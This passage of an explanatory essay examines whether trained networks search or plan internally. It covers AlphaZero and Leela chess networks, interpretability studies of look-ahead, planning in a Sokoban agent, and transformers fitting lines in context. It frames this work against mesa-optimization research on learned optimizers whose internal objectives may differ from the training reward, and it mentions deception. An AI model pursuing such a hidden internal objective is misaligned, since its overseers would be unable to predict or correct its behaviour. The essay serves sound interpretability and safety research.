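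He relates this to Demski's idea of control. A rocket aimed at a target keeps checking whether it is on course and makes corrections, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in any particular direction. The cart's fixed rule likewise contains no costs, only a number that moves the cart towards the mark. But that number is 0.618 because pushing adds to the cost. Representing only the desired position would give no basis for choosing this rule over pushing the cart all the way in one step, which has a cost of 200 instead of 161.8. A goal-model would therefore need some other way of handling such trade-offs to replace a utility function.

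Ngo thinks steering best describes agents that are already close to their goals, such as a chief executive trying to keep a company on a stable upward course. A high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far away to steer there and first has to select a plan. This suggests that selection is an outer loop that sets the target and control is an inner loop that pursues it. But Ngo offers an alternative in which the outermost loop is also control. On this view, people think of themselves as good, successful or popular, and they constantly adjust their lives to maintain this identity, partly by selecting goals and plans that fit it.

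A commenter objected that the student is still controlling in Demski's sense, because she can pursue only one career. A dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for her coach and takes the coach's favourite to a competition is closer to selecting. The student can indeed pursue only one career, but she can compare as many as she likes in her mind. Whether she is selecting therefore depends on whether one is analysing the careers she can pursue or the careers she can consider.

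Another commenter gave the decision transformer as an example of a program that pursues a goal with a predictive model but without a utility function or a search. Developers train the model on recordings of people or programs playing video games, then specify that the player eventually wins and have the model generate the action that such a player would be likely to take next. It plays decently and needs little computation, but it doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to a win, because its choice depends on implicit predictions about how the player will choose later actions. According to the commenter, fixing this completely would be equivalent to searching the tree of possible continuations, which can take a lot of computation.

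## Chess networks that move without a search program

In chess, researchers can measure what a tree search contributes by running the same trained network with and without it.

### AlphaZero's network and its search

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value that estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parts that produce the probabilities and the value are called the policy network and the value network, respectively.

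The search uses these numbers to decide which positions to examine. From the current position, it simulates a series of lines. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far and have seldom been tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result counts towards the average value of every move that led there. In a match, AlphaZero then plays the move it has tried most often.

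During training, the search ran 800 simulations for every move. Suppose 600 of them began with a knight move, 150 with a rook move and 50 with a pawn move. The search has then given the three moves shares of 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%, and training adjusts the network so that its own probabilities come closer to these. It also moves the network's value towards the actual result of the game. Both aims appear in the quantity that training reduces:

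(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value, π is each move's share of the simulations and p is the network's probability for that move. The full formula adds a small penalty for large parameters. The second term is lowest when the network's probabilities match the shares, so the network learns to predict the outcome of the search. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the improved search gives the network a better target.

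AlphaZero, using search, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. It examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed its search to the more promising ones.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, later ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program. When these two programs used search, they ran 400 simulations per move. The results are given as Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much against them.

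| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero's policy network would score about 2% against the full program, according to the standard formula. The value networks did better than the policy networks. A value network doesn't propose moves, so a program that relies on one has to evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best. This limited comparison may explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of network also learned from different targets.

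### What more computing time buys

AlphaZero combines the two kinds of optimization that Millidge separates in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Its tree search works out a move for the current position at run time, while its network is an amortised solution, a learned mapping from positions to moves.

With unlimited computing time, a search would find the best move, whereas a network with unlimited training would reproduce the distribution of answers in its training data. If those answers came from searches of 800 simulations, a perfectly trained network would play as those searches do, including their mistakes. AlphaZero gets past this limit by running new searches with the improved network.

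A search program can use extra time on a difficult position to examine more of the game tree, although the tree grows exponentially with depth. A trained network does the same amount of computation on every position, so extra computation helps only during training, where Millidge expects sharply diminishing returns.

Suppose a tournament changes the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A search program only needs a new rule for scoring finished games. With enough time it will find good moves, which may look nothing like its earlier play. A network without search would keep attacking the enemy king until somebody retrained it. Millidge expects this difference to matter for safety. A powerful search can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, so its safety depends on its objective. An amortised solution, such as the network, should mostly stay close to what it did before,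 and the main risk is that it generalizes badly.

This contrast is less clear if a single pass through a network can contain search. Millidge raised this possibility because the best way to predict the solution to a problem may be to solve it. He thought search would be difficult for the networks of the time, because a pass has a fixed number of steps, with no loops and no support for branching. A reader of his post replied that nobody really knows what kind of architecture search requires. A fixed number of layers rules out a search of unlimited depth, but one group of units could evaluate a knight move while another evaluates a rook move, and a later layer could keep the better move.

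### A transformer that learned from an engine's scores

Ruoss and colleagues investigated how well a network can imitate an engine that searches. They took 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The scoring, which would have taken about 24 years on a single machine, produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

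The largest model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicts which of 128 equal ranges Stockfish's score for the move falls into. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved using search. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data.

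The model still fell well short of the engine it had learned from. In the tournament it was rated 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, so it would score about 9% against that engine. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was also 2299, far below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this could be because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the model's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs, or because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable.

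One weakness came from the lack of planning. If one move leads to checkmate in three moves and another in five, both get the highest score. The model doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next, so it can switch between ways of winning and fail to win. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the model and Stockfish both rated all five above 99%. The player that earned these ratings on Lichess therefore used a search program, though only in positions it had practically won.

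Before each move, the program runs the network on every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest predicted score. Each prediction is an amortised solution, but the program as a whole is a selection process in Demski's sense.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move in one pass. In a comparison of small models, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the version that scores every move solved 83.3%. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides about 30 scores to train on but only one best move.

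These results don't show what happens inside a pass. Ruoss and colleagues noted that a transformer might learn to spread the steps of an iterative calculation across its layers. When they varied the depth and kept the number of parameters fixed, accuracy on puzzles rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with sixteen, and did not improve further with 32. The improvement is consistent with their idea, but depth also helps with many calculations that aren't searches.

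### Looking ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provided more direct evidence. It studied Leela's policy network without the tree search. The network was a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on the results of searches by an earlier version. It keeps separate numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square and leave the others alone.

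The researchers wanted positions in which a player has to look ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, since there would be no reason to expect to find the right continuation inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turns separately.

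If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used a technique called activation patching, running Leela on the original board but replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

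The researchers measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

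A second set of experiments traced how information about the third move reaches the first. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in its input, which here are the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

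Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the information flowing out of the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that lands there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, as one would expect if these heads help work out what the piece could do next.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate model that takes Leela's activations as input. Given the first move's landing square as well, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on an untrained copy of Leela. All these figures come from difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

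### One line of play or several

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which they said one might call search. That is the important question for a definition based on selection. Someone who has learned the knight sacrifice from a book may picture the rook on h4 before she touches the knight, and she may drop the idea if a black piece guards that square. Her choice depends on a future move, but she has considered only one line. To show that she selects, one would need evidence that she evaluated a second line as well and used both evaluations to choose. Considering a single line would count as search only in a sense as broad as Newell and Simon's.

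Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for a second line in the same network, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. The network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to begin the other line. So the network's choice depends on later moves in both lines.

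This is still not conclusive. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that makes line B less likely makes the alternatives more likely, even if the network scores each first move independently. Even if the network scores two moves by what follows and picks the higher score, that may not be enough to count as selection. An image classifier also scores every label and picks the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues did not count it as an optimizer. For Leela to differ, its scores would have to measure how well each line turns out. They might instead measure only how often a tree search would try the move, which is what the network is trained to predict. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

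Cruz also extended the earlier work to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could predict the seventh move better than it could from an untrained network, though not well. The layer-12 head mattered most in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn captures the knight on g6. In puzzles where the first three moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. This dependence on the type of position looks more like specialized mechanisms than a general search procedure. But the layer-12 head also responded to similar patterns later in a line, so it isn't tied to one depth.

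### When look-ahead loses

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. Playing strength rose from 351 at the input to 2268 at the end, with much of the gain in the last few layers. But in many puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the right move and the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same tests of difficulty as the earlier study.

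They then repeated the patching, the test of the layer-12 head and the probe. The results resembled those for solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. For example, the probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network represented the winning continuation but played a different move. Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead.

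Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so this doesn't mean that the network should always play more boldly.

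The network was trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles, so the researchers checked how well that search handled the forgotten puzzles. The move it tried most often was correct in 99.4% of them, so a network that imitated the search perfectly would have solved nearly all of them. Such positions had probably never come up in training. Millidge expects this kind of failure from an amortised solution, in which a habit that suits familiar positions carries over to an unfamiliar one. The full engine finds the winning moves if it has enough time to search.

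In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. In those puzzles, a program that used the value output to compare just these two positions would have picked the correct move.

These findings weaken one argument for defining optimizers by their internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues expected a searching model's internal objective to be informative about its behaviour, but that requires the result of the search to determine what the model does. In the forgotten puzzles, a part of the network that seems to look ahead correctly doesn't determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran causal experiments on only one.

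Newer networks play very well without a search program. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one such network, BT4, won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, using a single pass per move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that BT4 also learned by imitating recorded searches. Search remains useful even with better networks. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that improved Leela's play both with and without tree search.

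### How the definitions classify the network alone

Suppose Leela's policy network plays the only winning move in a position with 30 legal moves. With a random legal move as the baseline, Yudkowsky's measure gives the network log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The full engine would get the same score for playing that move.

Under Flint's definition, the network, the board and the opponent may form an optimizing system when the opponent is a club player but not when it is a strong engine, even though the network is the same in both cases.

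In Demski's terms, the network is a controller, like any chess program. Whether it also performs selection, or search as Vendrov defines it, depends on whether the lines in Cruz's puzzles count as options that it evaluates. Both definitions fit Ruoss and colleagues' main program more clearly, because it evaluates every legal move separately, although 30 evaluations are very few by Vendrov's standards. By Wentworth's criterion, the network isn't a general-purpose search, however far it looks ahead, because it can't take on a new objective, such as trying to get checkmated, without retraining.

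Hubinger and colleagues' definition clearly includes the full engine, which searches through lines of play for those with a high expected result. The evidence is incomplete for the policy network alone. It represents and uses future moves, but nobody has shown that it compares lines by an explicit score. The network's value output is such a score, but the policy often conflicts with it in the forgotten puzzles. Experiments on other networks, including some that learned to plan in the box-pushing game Sokoban, are relevant to whether training can produce this kind of comparison between lines.

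## Sokoban networks that learned to plan

Leela's policy network learned by imitating a search program, so any search inside it could be a copy of one that programmers wrote. Networks that learn the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error have no search to imitate. Long before anyone had a detailed account of how one of these networks works, researchers disagreed about whether such training would produce search.

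### Short programs and fixed budgets

One reason to expect search is simplicity. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of their 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that some tasks need a very complex policy, while training methods tend to favour simple models. A short program that searches for good moves can replace a long list of them.

Their example is a single long maze whose way out passes, say, 10,000 junctions, each with a left and a right turn. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take only 2,000. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it could produce the general program even though it used only this one maze. A search program loses this advantage in noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules give perfect play, and in tasks with no structure, such as learning random labels.

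Vendrov replied in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that program length is the wrong measure of simplicity here, because it leaves out how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead works within a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. In the maze, following the list takes one lookup per junction, while a search may also have to explore many dead ends, which takes more computation.

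Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected learned search to be more likely in recurrent networks, which carry intermediate results from one step to the next and so don't have to finish a calculation before each output. But they expected a penalty on running time to discourage it, because training would then do more of the computation in advance. They also thought gradual training might never reach a search program if half-built versions performed badly.

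Wentworth answered with his idea of general-purpose search, which saves computation through shortcuts such as problem relaxation. A model can also reuse this search on parts of a problem. These advantages don't depend on the program being short.

Vendrov's exception for randomized mazes follows from his point about efficiency. If no shortcut exists, search is as efficient as the alternatives, or nearly so, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favor search.

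### A puzzle with irreversible pushes

Sokoban is close to this exception. The player walks around a small warehouse and has to push every box onto a target. She can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target loses the level. The standard training set contains 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes on an 8 × 8 floor and its own arrangement of walls. Some rules apply to every level, such as keeping boxes out of corners without targets, but they don't determine which box to move first or which way to push it around a wall. Sokoban belongs to a class of problems, called PSPACE-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

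In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on these levels by reinforcement learning. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was "model-free", meaning that they didn't give the network a model of how the game responds to pushes or train it to predict those responses. They didn't give it a planning program either.

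The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines that square's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move, and their numbers carry over to the next move.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Networks with the structure of a planning method built in solved 56% to 84% under the same conditions. Recurrence helped but wasn't essential for a good score, since a large network without it reached 96%.

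Memorized solutions can't explain the network's success on new levels, and the network could hardly have stored them all anyway. The median solution to a training level is 30 moves long, or 60 bits at two bits per move, so solutions to all 900,000 levels would take about 54 million bits. A later copy of the network has 1.29 million parameters, or about 41 million bits if each parameter takes 32. The compression argument applies to this kind of situation, though a set of good general rules would also be much shorter than a list of solutions.

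Guez and colleagues proposed judging whether a network plans by what it can do, rather than by its mechanism. Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead in a model, but they asked whether a network that emulates such look-ahead almost perfectly should also count as planning. They said a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. Their agent trained with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% when it faced seven.

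One experiment tested whether the network could use extra time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The extra steps improved results by about 5% on medium levels, which a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts. A recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but more than 16 lowered it slightly. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

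The agent also walks in circles, mostly in the first five steps of a level, even though it loses points for every step. Making it stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the circles seem to matter because they give the agent time to compute, not because of where it goes.

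More time would help almost any calculation that needs several passes. A network would take longer to trace a route from a box to a distant target than to a nearby one, even if it never considered another route. We have to examine the network's internal computations to find out whether it considers alternatives.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. These conditions are stricter than those of Guez and colleagues because they concern what happens inside the agent, but they don't require a separate model of the game.

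The researchers looked for plans by training probes on the network's activations. For any square, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each probe multiplies the square's 32 numbers in one layer by a set of weights for each of the five answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights, a probe could hardly compute a plan by itself, and similar probes trained on the picture of the board did far worse.

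The answers mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. They become more accurate if the agent stands still for five steps before it starts. In harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also altered the activations. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent takes the short route without intervention. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those for random patterns of similar size.

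| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Changing a box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These were 200 simple, handmade levels of each type. In the 2024 experiments, which used difficult levels from the standard set, changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The figure rises to 82.5% if only one of the three alternative directions has to work without getting the box obviously stuck. The agent often resisted pushes that would have ruined the level, and it usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped interfering.

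The plans therefore affect what the agent does, but the evidence that the network evaluates them was weaker. Bush and colleagues showed examples in which a route that ran into an obstacle changed to a longer one that worked, or in which two boxes swapped targets. They also saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, as in a standard method called bidirectional search. But a process that revises a single plan could produce the same behavior without comparing it with another.

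In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues applied a stricter test, defining search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They probed the network for the value of each plan and found nothing. The levels where extra time helped were also not those where the route-finding algorithm A* has to examine the most positions. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had no evidence that it held two at once.

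### How routes grow and compete

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a group with several of the same members, changed their minds. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 maps of the board, called channels, for a total of 96 across the three layers. Some channels correspond to a direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

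The researchers classed 59 channels as path channels because these store the future moves of boxes or of the agent. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To check whether the larger drop came only from erasing more channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

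Some of these channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. For example, if two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over. The second push then moves to a short-term channel.

Because the plan is stored so simply, the researchers could work out from the network's weights how it grows. The first layers mark squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend each route by one square per update, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. For instance, if a square is marked "right", the weights also mark the square to its right. The weights for turning are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

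Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same weights that extend a route carry these values back along it. In one level, a route growing back from the target reached a junction, continued upwards, turned right and hit a wall. The negative values spread back to the junction and weakened the route until the other branch became stronger. The new route then met the one growing from the box. When the researchers changed the values at the wall from negative to positive, the network kept the bad route, and its plan went through the wall.

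They tested this in 512 levels, wherever a route had lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

The most important finding for a selection-based definition comes from a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. The network represented both routes at the same time with nearly equal strength, and the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other within about two steps.

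A simplified calculation shows how a small lead can be decisive. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and each update subtracts half of each direction's strength from the other's. After one update they are at 0.35 and 0.2, and after two they are at 0.25 and 0.025. A third update makes "right" negative, leaving only "down". The real weights also let each direction reinforce itself. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained.

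### Comparing routes without measuring them

This is much closer to selection than anything the 2024 work found. The network generates at least two routes, holds them at the same time and keeps the stronger one. The earlier work probed for a value attached to each plan, but the routes compete at individual squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search algorithm needs. The following parts of the DRC seem to correspond to them:

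| Component | Closest match in the DRC |
|---|---|
| A representation of states | The grid, with planned moves stored at each square |
| A model of where each action leads | Weights that mark the next square in a given direction, and negative values at obstacles |
| A rule for what to explore next | Larger weights for going straight than for turning |
| A value for choosing between plans | The strength of each route where routes compete |

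The network has only a partial model of the game, but it learned that model without being trained to predict the game. The most doubtful match is between route strength and value. Training took off 0.1 points for every step, so a proper estimate of reward would favour a short route over a long one. To test whether route strength does this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the researchers left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, the network kept the short one.

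So the network usually chooses short routes because they take fewer updates to complete, not because it measures their length. It could still be searching. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for mazes, finds the shortest route without comparing lengths. It explores outwards from the start at the same speed in every direction and returns the first route to reach the exit. Testing whether a route has reached the exit serves as its evaluation. Newell and Simon required only a test like this and a generator of candidates for a problem-solver.

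It is harder to say whether the DRC represents its objective. Eight of its channels mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, and routes start from targets and stay strong if they connect. This could be called a representation of the goal of getting boxes onto targets, but the preference for connected routes is spread over the weights that extend, weaken and suppress them, and no separate part scores a finished plan. The network also outputs an estimate of future reward, probably by counting the squares on its planned routes, but this estimate is used for training and doesn't determine the move.

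Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless consider it settled that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist, with the DRC as an example. They argue that it has an internal planning process and a learned value function, which differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search through options and an explicitly represented objective. The search is now fairly well supported, but the DRC has such an objective only if route strength counts as a score, and the experiment with the two unfinished routes shows that this score follows the reward only loosely.

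The account also leaves out some of what makes Sokoban difficult. The researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which often determines whether a level can still be solved. Moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The evidence that the network compares plans concerns alternative routes for one box, and the network may choose the order of the boxes in some other way.

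Wentworth's criterion gives a mixed result too. The DRC can't take on a new objective, such as clearing all boxes off the targets, without retraining, but it does handle many problems of the same kind. The last part of the network only accepts boards of the training size, so in 2024 the researchers replaced it with probes, and the rest then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. In a simple zigzag level, it failed on every board of 16 × 16 or more, no matter how much time it had. The later paper explains that large levels fail because a route loses strength as it gets longer. A route-finding program written by a person would not have had this weakness. Multiplying the weights that update the grid by 1.2 was enough to solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25.

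### Looking for parts of a search

A wider definition could give a clearer verdict but wouldn't help much, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Searching for Searching for Search*. Researchers look for search inside networks because they hope to find the goal it serves and perhaps replace that goal. Showing that a network doesn't search would also be useful, since it would suggest that the network generalizes less well, which could make deception less likely. If the definition is too wide, researchers have nothing specific to check for, though one that is too narrow may miss the kind of search a network uses.

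Hudson compared several search algorithms, hoping to find a fairly tight definition that covered them all. The result was too broad to clarify much, and many of the processes it covered didn't point to any overall goal. Even a thermostat can be described as searching over two options, "up" and "down". A single pass through a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics, and at that level of detail, selection and control both consist of heuristics.

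If search is defined widely enough, the fixed rule of the cart in the earlier example searches over possible pushes, just as the DRC searches over routes. The term then no longer distinguishes the DRC, which will abandon a route that hits a wall, from the cart, which will keep following its rule even when the motor runs backwards.

Hudson instead proposes looking for the substeps of search and watching how they combine during training. The 2025 work on Sokoban does much of this. It identifies which weights extend a route, which values weaken it and which connections make routes compete, and it tests most of these by interfering with them. People can accept those results even if they disagree about whether to call the whole process "search".

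### What the result means for the compression argument

The DRC is evidence against the view that gradient descent doesn't produce inner search, but Vendrov never claimed that it was impossible, and Sokoban resembles the exception he made. He assumed that search uses computation the network could have used elsewhere. But in the DRC, each update extends every route on the board at once, so a second route takes no extra time. This depends on the network's grid matching the board, and a task without such a layout might not allow the same saving.

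The compression argument doesn't get clear support either. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing as one source of simplicity, and the DRC applies the same weights at every square. It therefore can't easily learn separate moves for each part of the board, while a rule for extending routes works everywhere. But the network's designers chose that constraint. The results don't show that gradient descent would have favored the shorter solution without it. They also don't show that the network learned to extend routes because the method was compact, rather than because it solved more levels.

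The Sokoban results bear on the worry that gradual training might not be able to reach a search process at all. Taufeeque and colleagues examined copies of the network saved at different stages of training. In the earliest copies, the connections between directions showed no sign of competition. These connections changed rapidly between 10 and 19 million steps. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the two billion training steps, the full pattern of self-reinforcement and mutual suppression was in place. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most of them showed the same competition between directions.

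## Language models: regression in the prompt, planned rhymes and written reasoning

The Sokoban network stores its plans on a grid that matches the board, so researchers knew where to look for them. A language model has no such layout. It is a transformer that reads text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a single pass through its layers. To find out what one pass can compute, several groups trained small transformers to fit a line, a problem that mathematicians understand completely.

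### Fitting a line inside a prompt

Suppose a prompt lists the student's two spring readings, a load of 1 with a stretch of 2 and a load of 2 with a stretch of 5, and then gives a load of 3. The transformer has to predict the stretch. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. In training, each prompt describes a different spring, so the transformer can't just store one value of w in its parameters. The parameters also don't change while it reads the prompt, so anything it computes about this spring exists only in its activations.

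In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on problems with eight inputs instead of one and compared their predictions with those of standard methods. The predictions of their best model, which had 16 layers, closely matched those of exact least squares, which sets the derivative to zero. They matched those of a single gradient descent step, or of averaging over the nearest examples, much less closely.

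The agreement held even when the prompt didn't determine the answer. Suppose two weights stretch a spring by a total of 2, and the student wants to know how much each contributes. The contributions could be 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. Least squares conventionally picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared contributions, here 1 and 1, and the transformer's predictions matched that choice.

With noisy data, the transformer best matched ridge regression, which pulls the answer towards zero. For the student's readings, least squares divides 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 by 1² + 2² = 5, which gives 2.4. Ridge regression adds a number λ to the 5, so λ = 1 gives 2. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of w across problems, and this λ also best described the transformer. Smaller models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression even without noise, and a model with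 one layer was closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close.

### A gradient step in one layer

It may seem odd that a transformer could do gradient descent on w when it has no place set aside for w. But the student's first step from w = 0 gave w = 1.2, which predicts a stretch of 3.6 for a load of 3, and she could have got this prediction without calculating w. She multiplies each stretch by its load and by the new load, adds up the results and multiplies by 0.1:

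0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 5 × 2 × 3) = 3.6.

An attention layer does much the same. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier ones, weighted by the result of each comparison.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out parameters that make one attention layer perform exactly one gradient step. They simplified the layer by removing the softmax, a function that turns the comparisons into shares adding up to 1. Then they trained such a layer from scratch. Its parameters matched the ones they had worked out, except in scale, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that did equally well. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with smaller steps, the error kept falling as it does in gradient descent.

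Deeper models did better than the same number of gradient steps as they had layers. A variant of gradient descent called GD++ described them well. It also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking them along the directions in which they vary most, so that one step size suits every direction.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that full transformers use a faster method than gradient descent. One candidate is iterative Newton, which uses repeated multiplication instead of division. To find 1/5, it starts with a guess m and repeatedly updates it to 2m − 5m². The student can then multiply each guess by 12 to get an estimate of w. The table starts from m = 0.1 and compares these estimates with those from her gradient descent.

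| Value of w | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.2 |
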